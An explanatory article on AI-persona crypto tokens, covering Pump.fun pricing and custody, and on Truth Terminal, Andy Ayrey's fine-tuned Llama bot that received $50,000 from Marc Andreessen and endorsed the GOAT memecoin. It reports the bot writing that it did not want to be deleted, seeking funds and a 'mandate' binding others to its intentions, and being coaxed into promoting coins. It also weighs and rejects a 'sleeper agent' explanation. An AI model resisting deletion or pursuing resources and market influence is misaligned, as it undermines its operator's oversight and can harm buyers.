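# AI agent personas and crypto wealth: Truth Terminal and the agent tokens

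## Wallets, memecoins and AI personas

An agent token is a crypto token that its sellers market as linked to a particular AI agent, which is a language model combined with software that acts on what the model writes. Most agent tokens are also memecoins, which are built around a joke or a public figure and carry no claim on any business or income. Trading in agent tokens took off in late 2024. A chatbot persona called Truth Terminal had received about $50,000 in bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen, and it then became the face of a memecoin worth hundreds of millions of dollars on paper. Widely shared posts described it as an AI on its way to becoming a millionaire.

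A name like Truth Terminal covers a model, a persona and the operator behind them. The model is a very large set of numbers, fixed by training, that a computer uses to work out a likely continuation of the text it receives. The persona is the character that the model plays in public, with a name, a manner of speaking and usually an account on the social network X. The operator is the person or company that runs the software, writes the instructions that set the character, pays for the computer and holds the account's password. The operator can change any of this or switch it off. One model can play thousands of personas at once, and an operator can swap the model under a persona without telling its followers. When people say that a persona has money, they mean that they associate a blockchain address with its name.

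### Keys and addresses

A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers keep in identical copies. It shows how much each address holds but not who owns the address. Spending from an address requires a private key, which is a very large secret number. Wallet software picks this number at random, computes a public key from it, and derives the address from the public key. In practice, nobody can reverse the computation to find the private key. To make a payment, the software uses the private key to sign the payment details. The computers that keep the ledger check the signature against the public key and accept the payment if the signature is valid and the balance is sufficient. They don't check who made the payment or whether it was a person or a program.

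A wallet therefore stores keys rather than coins, as explained in *Crypto Asset Custody Basics for Retail Investors*, a bulletin by staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The bulletin likens the public key to an e-mail address, which other people need to send something but cannot use to open the account. It compares the private key to a password. Unlike a bank password, which the bank can reset, a private key cannot be replaced, so whoever loses the only copy loses the funds.

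An address posted by a chatbot is therefore no evidence of who can spend from it. An address is a string of a few dozen characters, which the operator can put in the model's instructions or post from the account by hand. A stranger can also sometimes get a model to repeat an address by including it in a message. The private key may be on the operator's laptop the whole time. A signed message is better evidence, because only someone with the key could have produced the signature. But it doesn't show who that was or how many other copies of the key exist, since copying a key leaves no trace on the ledger.

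Payments out of the address also do not show whether the model or the operator initiated them. If the model writes an instruction to send ten dollars and the operator's program carries it out, the ledger entry looks exactly like one the operator made by hand.

### Who can hold a key

Custody means holding the key, which gives the holder the practical power to move the funds. In the simplest arrangement, one person keeps the key on a phone or an offline device. Several people can also share control through a multi-signature wallet ("multisig"), in which each has a separate key and an agreed number of them, say two out of three, must sign to move the funds. A company can also hold keys for its customers, as crypto exchanges do. According to the SEC bulletin, those customers may lose access if the company is hacked, shuts down or goes bankrupt.

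A smart contract, which is a program stored on the blockchain, has an address but needs no private key. It releases funds when the conditions in its code are met. Many contracts also let an administrator's address replace the code or withdraw the balance, and whoever can sign for that address effectively has custody of the funds.

When people say an agent controls its own money, they usually mean one of two arrangements. In the first, the operator puts the wallet's key on the server that runs the agent, so the software can sign payments without a human approving each one. Anyone with administrator access to the server can still copy the key, including the operator and quite possibly the hosting company. In the second, the key is kept in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter. A TEE can hold a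 key that no person has seen, but this instead requires trusting the chip's maker and whoever wrote the code inside or can update it.

### From launch to liquidity pool

Making a token takes almost no money or skill. Pump.fun is a launchpad, a service on which anyone can create and sell a token, and it runs on the Solana blockchain, whose own coin is SOL. On its front page, *Launch and trade memecoins on Solana*, Pump.fun promises "no liquidity to seed, no presales, no team allocations". A program quotes a price from the first second, so the creator does not have to find a first buyer.

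*Predicting the success of new crypto-tokens* (Marino, Naviglio and colleagues, 2026) describes how the program issued and priced tokens as of September 2025. The program creates one billion tokens, offers 793.1 million for sale and keeps 206.9 million back. A formula called the bonding curve sets the price. It treats the sale as a pool that starts with 30 SOL and 1,073 million tokens, although the 30 SOL and about 280 million of the tokens are fictitious and exist only to set the price. The product of the two quantities must stay constant. Each purchase adds SOL and removes tokens, which raises the price of the next token. The price has risen almost fifteenfold by the time the last of the 793.1 million tokens is sold.

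This rule strongly favors early buyers. Ignoring fees, someone who spends 1 SOL at the very start gets about 34.6 million tokens, or 3.5% of the supply. If the sale completes, those tokens are worth about 14 SOL at the final sale price. The creator can be that first buyer, which weakens the promise of "no team allocations". Marino and colleagues found that creators systematically run pump-and-dump schemes, driving up a token's price and then selling their holdings to later buyers.

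Once buyers have put in 85 SOL, the sale ends and the token "graduates". The program drops the fictitious entries and opens a liquidity pool, a stock of two assets against which anyone can trade, with the 85 SOL on one side and the 206.9 million reserved tokens on the other. The price stays the same at the switch, but selling then lowers it faster than it did on the curve. If holders sold all their tokens back, together they would receive 85 SOL just before graduation but only about 67 SOL just after. Marino and colleagues attribute the creators' incentive to sell before graduation to this change. In 2024, when the first agent tokens appeared, graduated tokens went to an outside exchange called Raydium. Pump.fun switched to its own exchange in March 2025, according to The Block's *Pump.fun launches DEX called PumpSwap to instantly migrate graduated tokens*.

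Few tokens graduate. *The Memecoin Phenomenon* (2025) reports that the daily graduation rate was below 2% even at its peak in the last three months of 2024, when Truth Terminal's token was new. For January 2025, The Defiant's *Pump.fun token graduation rate plummets* reports 24,000 graduates out of 1.7 million launches, or 1.4%. Marino and colleagues counted 4,338 out of 655,770 in September 2025, or about 0.66%.

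In July 2026 the independent researcher Arati Uday Kamat reported a far lower rate, with only 0.198% of 832,941 launches graduating within 24 hours. Exchange blogs and news sites repeated the figure in many languages, but Kamat has since withdrawn it. Kamat (2026), in *What Auditing 832,941 Pump.fun Launches Taught Me About Memecoin "Success"*, explains the error. The blockchain records every graduation, but Kamat's program did not read the blockchain's full history. Instead, it fetched a list of the 50 newest coins once a minute. It recorded a graduation if it found a coin marked as complete, and a "timeout" if it had not done so within 24 hours.

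The problem is that coins quickly fall off a list of 50. The replacement paper, Kamat's *Auditing Collector-Generated Graduation Labels on Pump.fun* (2026), covers 749,816 launches in 29 days, or about 18 a minute. At that rate, a typical coin would have left the list in around three minutes. A token whose sale completed an hour after launch was recorded as a timeout unless it happened to reappear on the list. The paper retracts the graduation rate.

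Errors of this kind lower the rate because they count missed graduations as failures. The Block's *Pump.fun token graduation rate jumps after BOOST changes launch incentives* (2026) reports a rate of 6.7% on one day in late July, roughly eight times the June average. That implies about 0.8% for June, which suggests the withdrawn figure was too low by a factor of about four, though Kamat's data stop on 10 June, so the two periods only partly overlap.

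The July jump followed a change to Pump.fun's rules. About a fifth of the money that used to stay locked in each new pool now went to automatic purchases of the token in its first five minutes, and the program then destroyed the tokens it had bought. Traders who expected those purchases bid harder for tokens close to the threshold. A token graduates once it has attracted 85 SOL from buyers, but some of them may be buying only for the five minutes that follow, so graduation is not a sign of lasting value.

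### What a holder can actually get

A token's market capitalisation is its last traded price multiplied by the number of tokens in existence. The same calculation gives a useful rough measure of a large company's size, but it can be badly misleading for a memecoin, because the last trade may have been tiny and its price is applied to every token. A newly graduated Pump.fun token has a market capitalisation of about 411 SOL, which Marino and colleagues put at roughly $69,000, but its pool holds only 85 SOL.

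How much a seller receives from such a pool is a matter of simple algebra. Let the pool hold x tokens and y dollars, and ignore fees. The product xy has to stay constant. A holder who sells d tokens raises the token side to x + d, so the dollar side has to fall to xy/(x + d), and the seller gets the difference:

y − xy/(x + d) = y·d/(x + d)

At the last price, y/x, the same tokens were worth y·d/x on paper. The seller therefore receives the fraction x/(x + d) of the paper value, which depends on the size of the sale relative to the pool's stock of tokens. With 10 million tokens and $1 million in the pool, the price is $0.10. A holder of another 10 million tokens has $1 million on paper but receives $500,000 for selling them all. The sale also lowers the starting price for the next seller to $0.025.

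| Tokens sold at once | Value on paper | Received | Price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $10,000 | $9,901 | $0.098 |
| 1 million | $100,000 | $90,909 | $0.083 |
| 10 million | $1 million | $500,000 | $0.025 |
| 100 million | $10 million | $909,091 | $0.0008 |

However many tokens the holder brings, the proceeds cannot reach $1 million, since the pool contains no more than that.

Patient sellers can get more than the formula predicts by selling in small lots while new buyers refill the pool. A popular token also trades in several pools and on ordinary exchanges, so they can spread their sales. But the ledger is public, so other holders can watch a well-known address and sell as soon as its tokens move, in which case the seller may get less than the formula predicts.

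### Free tokens for famous addresses

Anyone can send tokens to an address without the owner's permission, and makers of memecoins have long used this for promotion. They send part of the supply to a famous person's known address and can then truthfully say that the person holds the token. The best-known target was Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. According to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin donates more than $60M to charity after selling meme tokens*, the makers of at least three dog-themed tokens sent him half of their supply. They apparently assumed that someone so rich would never bother to sell, so the tokens would stay off the market for good. The website of one of them, Shiba Inu, described the tokens as "burned".

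Only Buterin's restraint kept the tokens off the market until May 2021, when he sold some and gave others away. McGregor, Lau and Mukherji (2021), in *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India's COVID-19 crisis?*, reported that he gave 50 trillion Shiba Inu coins, a tenth of those available, to an Indian relief fund, a donation valued at an estimated $1.2 billion. Shiba Inu's price fell by 33%, cutting its market capitalisation by nearly $4 billion, while the fund was still working out how to sell. Kris Marszalek, the head of the exchange Crypto.com, told the reporters that the donation was probably worth much less, because trading was too thin to absorb so many coins. Stockhead, in *Vitalik Buterin strikes back at doggy coins with $80m rugpull*, was blunter about the billion-dollar headlines, saying that Buterin had already drained the liquidity pool.

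An AI persona with a large following and a published address attracts the same kind of gift. Senders want publicity, and a persona is more useful to them than Buterin because a chatbot that answers strangers may well mention a token if someone brings it up. People sent Truth Terminal new memecoins in that hope. A large balance at a persona's address can therefore be the result of other people's marketing. Paper value is least reliable for this kind of balance, since the address may hold a big share of a token whose pool is very small.

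### Four questions about control

Claims that an AI has become rich don't distinguish between who holds the wallet's key, who chooses the outputs, who can alter or stop the system, and who takes the gains and losses. These may be different people.

One can seldom answer the first question from the ledger alone, for the same reasons that a posted address is poor evidence. The other sources are the operator's statements, published code, and what happened when something went wrong. Who chooses the outputs is a separate question, and it matters because a persona's posts can move a token's price. The posts may come straight from the model, or the operator may pick one draft out of ten or write the post. An operator who picks or writes posts has influence over other people's money without using any key.

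The operator can usually alter or stop the system, but is rarely the only one who can. The company that supplies the model can withdraw it, X can suspend the account, and a contract's administrator may be able to freeze the funds. Gains and losses fall on people who may never have dealt with the operator, such as a token's anonymous creator, its first buyers and those who bought from them near the peak price. The launchpad earns a fee whether traders gain or lose. Blockworks' *Pump.fun (Bonding Curve)* gives Pump.fun's fee as 0.95% of every purchase and sale on the curve.

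## How Truth Terminal was made and won a bitcoin grant

Truth Terminal grew out of an experiment that Andy Ayrey, a web designer in New Zealand, began in March 2024. Anthropic had just released Claude 3 Opus, then its most capable language model, and Ayrey spent his evenings talking to it through the company's service for developers. He told the online magazine Pirate Wires that Claude would talk at length about consciousness or disappearing into the void if he approached the subject gently. To free up his evenings, he set two copies of the model talking to each other.

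### Two copies of Claude

The copies differed only in their starting text. One got a prompt, then popular with AI hobbyists, to imitate a command line, a text-only screen where a user types commands and reads the results. The other got a friendly letter. Know Your Meme's *Claude Backrooms* reproduces one version, which invites Claude to explore a simulated computer where it can run any command and offers the stop sequence Ctrl-C "if things get too intense". From then on, each copy's output became the other's next message.

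In the letter, Ayrey promised to guide the conversation. According to *Truth Terminal*, a reconstruction of events posted on the forum LessWrong, he never stepped in. The post also states that he had retrained Claude on material from the message board 4chan, but according to an attached correction, he only prompted the model.

Ayrey published the transcripts on a website, Infinite Backrooms, which he announced on 19 March. He told Pirate Wires that about a third of some 9,000 conversations arrived at ideas from Hinduism, Taoism and Buddhism. His letter probably encouraged this, but it can't be the whole cause, because Anthropic later saw a similar drift in its own tests. Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out* quotes the company's finding that two copies of Claude quickly turned to consciousness or their own existence in 90 to 100 percent of interactions. Anthropic could not explain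 the drift. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, an Anthropic researcher admits hoping that someone else would work out the reason after the company published the result.

In one of Ayrey's conversations, the two copies composed scripture for a religion about "goatse", an obscene photograph notorious on the early web. The "Goatse Gospel" reads like a mystical poem, with lines such as "The profane is the sacred, the sacred profane." Ayrey thought the joke would spread. He used another copy of Claude, which had not taken part in the conversation, to help him write a paper about it, "The Emergent Heresies of LLMtheism". LLMtheism is his word for the religions that large language models (LLMs) make up. In *Is an AI that developed its own meme-based religion about to become*, Ettinger quotes the paper's claim that such ideas might "break human cognitive and cultural constraints" because the models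 had become so coherent and inventive.

The paper had more effect as training data than through its human readers. According to the LessWrong post *Truth Terminal*, Ayrey included it in the training data for his next model. Claude had helped write the paper, which was about Claude's own output, and training on it made the new model keep returning to the subject.

### The model and its training data

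The new model was a version of Llama with about 70 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. The philosopher Lazar (2024), in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent*, describes it as fine-tuned on Ayrey's conversations with Claude. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller collection of text, so that its output shifts towards that text's style and subjects. Meta, which makes Llama, lets anyone download the parameters, so Ayrey could retrain the model and run it on rented computers, and Meta could not turn it off. Anthropic, by contrast, sets the terms for using Claude and can cut off a customer.

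The LessWrong post identifies Truth Terminal's model as Llama 3.1. Meta released Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024, two weeks after Andreessen's grant, so Truth Terminal must have started on an earlier version.

Ayrey had wanted a copy of himself that could carry on his conversations with Claude without him, but a mistake in his code skewed the training data. He told Pirate Wires that the program that assembled the data picked out far too many of the moments when he had said something that made Claude refuse, and these became the bulk of it. The resulting model resembled the teenage Ayrey who used to provoke people on internet forums, with a fixation on sex and on being noticed. It also wrote that it did not want him to delete it. Because it was trained largely on his attempts to get a reaction, the model produced more of them, and it proved very good at getting attention.

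How much data Ayrey used is less clear. He told Agnew, in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, that it was "maybe 500 megabytes", while the LessWrong post gives approximately 500 conversations plus the paper. These figures are hard to reconcile, because 500 megabytes of plain text is roughly 80 million words, which would make each conversation about 160,000 words, the length of a long novel. Either one figure is a garbled version of the other or Ayrey added a lot of other text. Andreessen believed Ayrey had added other text. In an October 2024 podcast, which survives in English as a translation back from Chinese in ChainCatcher's *a16z Talks GOAT* (2024), he recalled that Ayrey had fed the model internet lore, the complete works of the philosopher Nick Land, and media theorists such as Baudrillard and McLuhan.

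### How a post reached X

Truth Terminal first posted on X on 17 June 2024, according to Know Your Meme's *Truth Terminal*, so Ayrey must have misremembered when he later said he opened the account in July.

The model could use X only through Ayrey's software, which gave it a page of text that looked like a command-line session, with a list of commands and a reminder to keep going back to X. The model continued the text, and when the continuation contained the command for posting followed by words in quotation marks, those words became a candidate post. The input also included a limited stream of other people's posts, with some replies and private messages, so strangers could influence the model's output by writing to the account.

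Ayrey mediated between the model and the public. A language model gives a probability to each possible next word, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, so two runs from the same starting point can produce different texts. Ayrey told Agnew that he explored these variations by selecting branches, generating continuations from the parts he found salient, and working towards novelty. If an operator picks one of four continuations at each of five steps, the final text is one of 1,024 possible paths. Although the model wrote every word, a different operator would have ended up with a different text and, over time, a different character.

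Ayrey also filtered the bot's posts. International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* quotes him in July 2024 saying that its "tweets are its own", but that he checked them first for "isms and infohazards". By "isms" he presumably meant racism, sexism and the like, and an infohazard is an idea that does harm by spreading. That month he wrote that "there's no unsupervised posting yet", according to Know Your Meme. Lazar reports that by October Ayrey was removing racism, letting sexual content through and choosing which posts the account replied to. Ayrey told people that he had the account's password but did not write posts himself, and that he had deleted only two, both showing the goatse image.

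This makes Ayrey something like an editor of the account's many posts. The LessWrong post gives him a smaller role. It describes the account as posting autonomously and attributes its obsession with goatse to a "sleeper agent", meaning a model with a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. The account did not mention goatse in its first weeks. On 5 July it announced that it would now get its information from a 4chan board. About three days later, after a user asked a question containing the words "deep shitposts", a reply from the account mentioned goatse for the first time. After that, it posted about goatse almost constantly.

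A hidden trigger isn't needed to explain this. In the sleeper agent research that the post cites, the experimenters deliberately trained the trigger into the model. Truth Terminal's training data already contained the Goatse Gospel, and a suggestive question would make the topic more likely to come up. In ChainCatcher's translation, Andreessen describes a memory that carried earlier material forward, which would make repetition even more likely once the topic had appeared. Ayrey, who had written a paper on the Gospel, was also choosing the branches.

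### A grant instead of an investment

Ayrey had posted a picture of the model's plans for spending $5 million. On 8 July, Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), shared the post with the words "FREE @truth_terminal". The account repeated the plans in a reply. Later that day, it announced that it and Andreessen were discussing "buying me and releasing me".

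According to International Business Times, the bot then refused a sale and asked instead for a "mandate" that would oblige others to respect its intentions. Andreessen answered that he had thought the bot wanted to buy him. The bot agreed that this had been the original idea, but proposed that he commit to releasing the model, or an equally good one, as open source. Andreessen suggested a grant instead of an investment and asked what the bot needed.

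The answer first listed "a CPU to call my own", without a price. It put "AI tunings", or further rounds of training, at $10,000 to $15,000. Another $20,000 to $30,000 would go to "financial security", in case something impaired the bot's ability to make money. Ettinger found one more request in the thread, a small stipend for the bot's creator as "a token of appreciation". The two priced items total $30,000 to $45,000, so a $50,000 grant left at least $5,000 for the processor and the stipend. The CPU was a slightly odd item to list, because an ordinary one runs a model with 70 billion parameters very slowly. Such a model fills about 140 gigabytes of memory at the usual precision, and operators run it on several expensive graphics chips.

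The thread also included a plan for a crypto token, which the account would sell only to people who had engaged with it enough. The account said that this way, only people with a genuine interest in the project could sabotage it. So Andreessen had read about a token before he paid, although someone else created the token that later made the bot famous.

Andreessen called the terms "acceptable" and asked for a bitcoin address. The account posted one, and on 9 July he sent the money. He asked for no share in anything and later said he had set no conditions. He wrote that he looked forward to hearing how the projects went. The account accepted in a post, on the understanding that any money-making would fit its "core goals" of writing poetry, making fart jokes and thinking about the "goatse singularity".

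Another post from the same days, quoted in *Billionaire Marc Andreessen Gives An Artificial Intelligence LLM $50,000* (Walker, 2024), was a demand for protection from "tokenisation", although the account had just proposed a token. When Walker's outlet asked how the bot would use the money, the reply was that it would have Ayrey sing silly songs about goatse and then run a campaign to make him prime minister of New Zealand. Andreessen didn't think the bot had a coherent business plan. Ayrey had to decide which of these ideas to act on.

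The substance of Andreessen's recollections is more believable than the dates. In the October podcast he said that the bot had been active for eight or nine months, but its first post was only four months old. He also recalled finding it in late spring, which is only just possible because the account first posted on 17 June. Ben Horowitz, his co-founder and co-host, said he had at first suspected Ayrey of being a comic genius who wrote the posts himself. Ayrey sent both men logs of the model's conversations, and Andreessen said that Ayrey had convinced him that the model really did express itself this way. Such logs are good evidence that the model could produce the jokes, but they show little about how much Ayrey's selection improved the public version.

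### Where the bitcoin went

By Ettinger's account, the payment was 0.86643115 bitcoin, equivalent to $50,000 at about $57,700 per bitcoin.

According to Andreessen, Ayrey built the bitcoin wallet because the model's output had described one as if it already existed. The wallet was part of an "exocortex", an external brain connected to the internet that could carry out tasks. Andreessen said that Ayrey then gave the model access to the wallet, but it's unclear what access it could have had in July. Lazar wrote in October that the bot could act only through Ayrey. In the same month, Ayrey was still planning to add software that would let the model see how much the wallet held, so the model could hardly have been managing it. The LessWrong post calls the wallet Ayrey's.

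Ettinger found that whoever controlled the wallet had moved most of the money through a series of other wallets. Ordinary spending can produce the same pattern. Bitcoin's ledger records each amount received separately, and a payment has to spend that amount whole, much as a shopper hands over a banknote and gets change. If the owner of this wallet wanted to pay someone $1,000, or about 0.0173 bitcoin, the transaction would consume the entire 0.8664, send 0.0173 to the payee and return about 0.849 to the payer, less a fee. Wallet software normally sends the change to a new address, so after a few purchases the money has passed through a string of addresses that may all belong to the same person.

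The string of addresses would look much the same whether Ayrey sold the coins or moved them to a safer wallet. He had a reason to consider moving them because the address was now famous, and International Business Times reports that Conor Grogan, a director at the exchange Coinbase, had offered to help set up a secure wallet after the grant. Ettinger doesn't list the later addresses or the amounts, so we can conclude from the trail only that somebody with the key used it.

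Andreessen knew of one purchase, an image generator for the model, which could write but not draw. He said the model negotiated for it with Ayrey, who connected it for $1,000. The remaining $49,000 was unspent when Andreessen told the story in October. This is consistent with Ettinger's finding if most of the transfers were between addresses that Ayrey controlled. The negotiation was unusual because Ayrey was the seller, chose which of the model's outputs counted, and had to make any payment on its behalf.

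### Whether Andreessen funded an AI

When the story went viral in October, the popular version was that Andreessen had sent an AI agent $50,000 to help it escape into the wild. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* called this fake news. It argues that Andreessen was giving the money to Ayrey, because he knew that Ayrey personally controlled the account, changed the bot's code and could shut it down at any moment. In Protos' account, the talk of autonomy was a joke that both men kept up for their audience. Protos adds that Ayrey had the legal duties of an owner and promoter, which would make little sense if the bot were the recipient.

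Protos did not quote Andreessen on what he knew, but about a week later he acknowledged in the podcast that the grant had in effect meant sending money to Ayrey. Ayrey himself had sent him the model's logs, and Andreessen had dropped the idea of a formal investment offer because the model was just a random bot. The Information likewise described the gift as an apparent attempt to fund Ayrey's project.

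But Andreessen also insisted that he had negotiated with the bot. *Truth Terminal* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024), his firm's summary, describes him as deciding "to grant it $50,000 in Bitcoin", with the bot as the recipient. The project was a hobby for Ayrey, an obscure web designer, and the account had only a few dozen followers when Andreessen came across it. Andreessen kept reading because he found the posts funny. Without the model's output there would have been no grant, and the amount and purposes were settled in a thread that the model had largely written. Ayrey told Agnew that the model had persuaded him in the same way, "through the sheer force of its humor and stickiness", to act on its behalf.

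That reply is right about what attracted the money, but Protos's claim is about who received it. When a funny novel wins a prize, the money goes to its author. This comparison understates the model's role, since Ayrey did not write the sentences and could not have predicted them, but it holds for control of the money. Andreessen would have had to ask Ayrey if he wanted his money back, and if Ayrey had kept the bitcoin for himself, the model could only have written a complaint, which Ayrey could have declined to post.

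Ayrey also influenced the output. He had trained the model on his own conversations and picked which branches of its output to use, and he brought the $5 million plan to public notice. Whatever charmed Andreessen was therefore partly Ayrey's work, though nobody has measured how much. Publishing a week of unselected output alongside the posts would have been one way to measure this.

Even without the escape story, what the bot achieved is remarkable. Its jokes persuaded a rich stranger to send $50,000 to its operator, who had not written them and whom the stranger might otherwise never have heard of. A persona can attract money this way without holding the key to a wallet, as long as it has an audience and an operator willing to collect.

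### The 2025 grant list

Almost a year later, a16z officially named Ayrey in the third batch of recipients of its Open Source AI Grants, announced on 26 June 2025 in *Advancing Open Source AI Through Benchmarks and Bold Experimentation* (Radovanovic and Bornstein, 2025). The programme funds independent developers and researchers without taking a stake. His entry, listed as "Andy Ayrey (@truth_terminal)", gives his subject as AI autonomy and cultural influence, explored "through semi-autonomous agents".

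The announcement probably describes a second award, separate from the bitcoin. It gives no amount or payment date for Ayrey, does not mention bitcoin or the exchange on X, and presents him as part of the latest batch, eleven and a half months after Andreessen sent the money. Still, nothing public rules out that a16z listed the earlier gift late. There is some reason to connect the two, since Andreessen mentioned the firm's funding programme in the October podcast while talking about Ayrey and the hackers around him, and he called the $50,000 a research grant.

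The list names a person as the recipient, as Protos did when it described the first grant. But a few lines earlier, the announcement praises "researchers like truth_terminal", as if the account had done the research.

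## The Goatseus Maximus token and the value of Truth Terminal's holdings

Andreessen's bitcoin was a small part of the wealth people later credited to Truth Terminal. Nearly all the rest was in memecoins, which began to arrive in October 2024 after an unknown person named a token after one of the bot's jokes.

### October 2024

Swarms of bots on X pick out popular jokes and promote new coins based on them. The first token in the story was one of these coins, launched in honour of Fi, another AI account. According to Lazar, Fi's coin didn't take off, but an exchange between Fi and Truth Terminal probably brought Truth Terminal to the attention of the same traders.

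On 10 October, Truth Terminal's account posted an idea for a "new species of goatse" called Goatseus Maximus. The crypto news site Unchained reports that a few hours later someone using a wallet whose address starts with EZX7c created a token of that name on Pump.fun, with the ticker GOAT. In a BBC feature, *An AI became a crypto millionaire*, Walker (2025) reports that an anonymous account with few followers then sent the bot a link to the token. The creator was still anonymous when the feature came out a year later. Ayrey denied any part in the launch and nothing public connects him to it, although Lazar mentions that Ayrey had signalled in August that he intended to do something like this. The token's page on Pump.fun called it "the first meme created by @Truth_Terminal", which probably made it harder for readers to see that the bot had not made the token.

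Ayrey told the bot that it had apparently goaded traders into making a goatse memecoin. He then asked it several times whether it endorsed or condemned the coin, and compared the answers. "Basically in all of the branches it was like 'yep, I endorse this,'" he told Walker, so he approved the bot's post, which began "I endorse the $GOAT token on Solana". Squiffs reports in *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin* that GOAT launched at a market capitalisation of $4,000, roughly where the bonding curve starts every token, and had reached $19 million around the time of the endorsement.

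The Information wrote that the bot hyped the coin without prompting from Ayrey, which seems to conflict with his own account of asking it again and again. Squiffs also describes buyers of GOAT coaxing the bot into talking about the token, and quotes Ayrey's complaint that "100% of all of its probability branches right now are coin shilling" and that he would have to rethink how the bot handled mentions. The unanimous endorsement is therefore less impressive than it sounds, because if the input is full of people talking about GOAT, nearly every branch will be about GOAT too.

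On 12 October, an X user invited the bot to post a Solana address so that it could receive some of the new tokens. The account posted one, and within hours the address held about 1.9 million GOAT. The next day Ayrey tried to correct accounts of who had created the token. "Someone else did and tagged ToT which then endorsed it," he wrote in a post that ForkLog (2024) reproduces.

The correction did not spread widely. On Tuesday 15 October, an X account called AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes wrote that Andreessen had sent an AI agent $50,000 to help it escape, and that it had now "spawned" a crypto token worth $150 million. DL News' *Marc Andreessen distances himself from obscene memecoin GOAT after $300m surge* reports that GOAT doubled by the end of the day, while people who had misread the post spread the claim that a chatbot had created its own coin. One buyer was Arthur Hayes, a co-founder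 of the crypto exchange BitMEX. According to a post quoted by DL News, he "immediately aped in" (bought without looking into it first) when he heard that an AI had started a religion and a coin to go with it.

Andreessen said in a statement the same day, "I have nothing to do with the $GOAT memecoin." He added that he had not helped create it, had no financial interest in it and owned none. Nobody has produced evidence to the contrary, though his claims could not be confirmed from the ledger. According to Unchained, traders took even the denial as good news.

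GOAT reached $0.52 on 20 October and then fell sharply, because someone had spotted a spelling mistake in one of the bot's posts and concluded that a human was writing them. Lazar calls the inference mistaken, since language models can misspell words. It was certainly weak, because Ayrey had trained this model on his own chats, and a model trained on informal typing will reproduce some of the typos. The fall shows that buyers thought they were paying for a token started by a machine, since it gave them no claim on the bot or its income.

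The price soon recovered. Andreessen discussed the token on his podcast, saying "I think there is something serious here going on", and GOAT rose another 75% in a day, according to The Defiant's *GOAT Token Sparks Innovation in the Memecoin Trenches*. Andreessen had no stake in the token, but his comments moved its price considerably. GOAT reached almost $0.88 early on 24 October.

### The first million

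Lazar dates the "first AI agent millionaire" to the moment when GOAT hit $0.52. At that price, the bot's 1,933,208 tokens were worth $1,005,268, but they made up only 0.19% of a supply of just under one billion. Other people held the remaining 99.8%, worth about $519 million. The $150 million and $300 million figures in headlines about the bot's coin were therefore the value of holdings spread across some tens of thousands of traders. Someone who made the first purchase on the bonding curve with 1 SOL would have received about 34.6 million GOAT, eighteen times the bot's holding.

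Most of these tokens came from a trade rather than directly from a gift. ChainCatcher's *What does Truth Terminal's wallet contain* (2024) traces them to a single swap on 13 October, in which the wallet exchanged 500 million tokens of a copycat coin, which the article calls "fake" GOAT, for 1.86 million of the real one. Only about 73,000 real GOAT came in any other way. Unchained says the tokens arrived on 12 October, but the two reports probably describe the same transaction in different time zones. Strangers had given the bot the worthless-looking copycat tokens, and somebody with the private key traded them. Without that swap, the GOAT in the wallet would have been worth about $38,000 on the day the bot supposedly became a millionaire.

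The owner could probably have turned most of the holding into cash. In mid-October, when GOAT's market capitalisation was $268 million and the bot's tokens were worth $526,000, Unchained estimated that GOAT's two biggest pools held $5.6 million. Such figures normally include both sides of a pool, so about $2.8 million of it would have been SOL and the rest GOAT. By the constant-product formula, selling all the bot's tokens at once would have raised about $443,000, or 84% of their paper value, and pushed the price down by 29%. This supports Lazar's guess that the bot could realise a good chunk of its million, especially if the seller took a few days over it. By contrast, if GOAT's other holders had all sold into those pools, they could have taken out at most $2.8 million between them, about 1% of the market capitalisation.

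### From one million to forty

The wallet soon filled with other tokens, and estimates of its value diverged. On 15 October, Arkham's *Terminal Of Truths* (2024) put the total at about $656,000, almost all of it in GOAT. On 24 October, CryptoRank's *“Truth Terminal” Turns $50k into $3.9M Trading Solana Memecoins* reported $3.9 million, while Unchained counted $1.4 million in GOAT and $8 million in other tokens. ChainCatcher's breakdown on 25 October implied a total of about $22.5 million.

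The word "trading" in CryptoRank's headline is wrong. The $50,000 was bitcoin and was not used in these transactions. Apart from the one swap, ChainCatcher found only two purchases, of the coins Baxter and GOATGOSPEL, for 2 SOL each. Both coins had lost value a day later.

The gap between $3.9 million and $22.5 million comes largely from two tokens. ChainCatcher's higher total includes $10.8 million for the wallet's remaining 902 million copycat GOAT tokens and $5.8 million for a coin called PlanetAI. Without them, the wallet was worth about $5.9 million. PlanetAI's makers had sent the bot 791.5 million tokens, almost 80% of the supply, and ChainCatcher describes trading in the rest as very thin.

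Selling the gift's 791.5 million tokens when the price later stood at $0.0073 would have raised about $144,000, or 2.5% of the $5.8 million, assuming an ordinary Pump.fun token with one pool. The gift almost exactly matches the 793.1 million tokens that Pump.fun sells on its curve, so perhaps somebody bought out the whole curve, which takes about 85 SOL, and gave the tokens away. The pool would then have opened with 85 SOL and 206.9 million tokens. With SOL at about $170, the later price implies that the pool had come to hold about 20 million tokens and $148,000. Extra pools would raise the estimate, but not by much, because only a fifth of the supply was outside the wallet.

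Traders also created SCOOP after searching the logs of Ayrey's two Claudes and finding an outline for a coin in which the speaker, who calls himself Tim, wants half the supply. They sent that share to Truth Terminal. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding* valued the bot's SCOOP at over $7 million early one morning and $4.4 million by the time of writing. In ChainCatcher's breakdown on 25 October, it was down to about $2 million.

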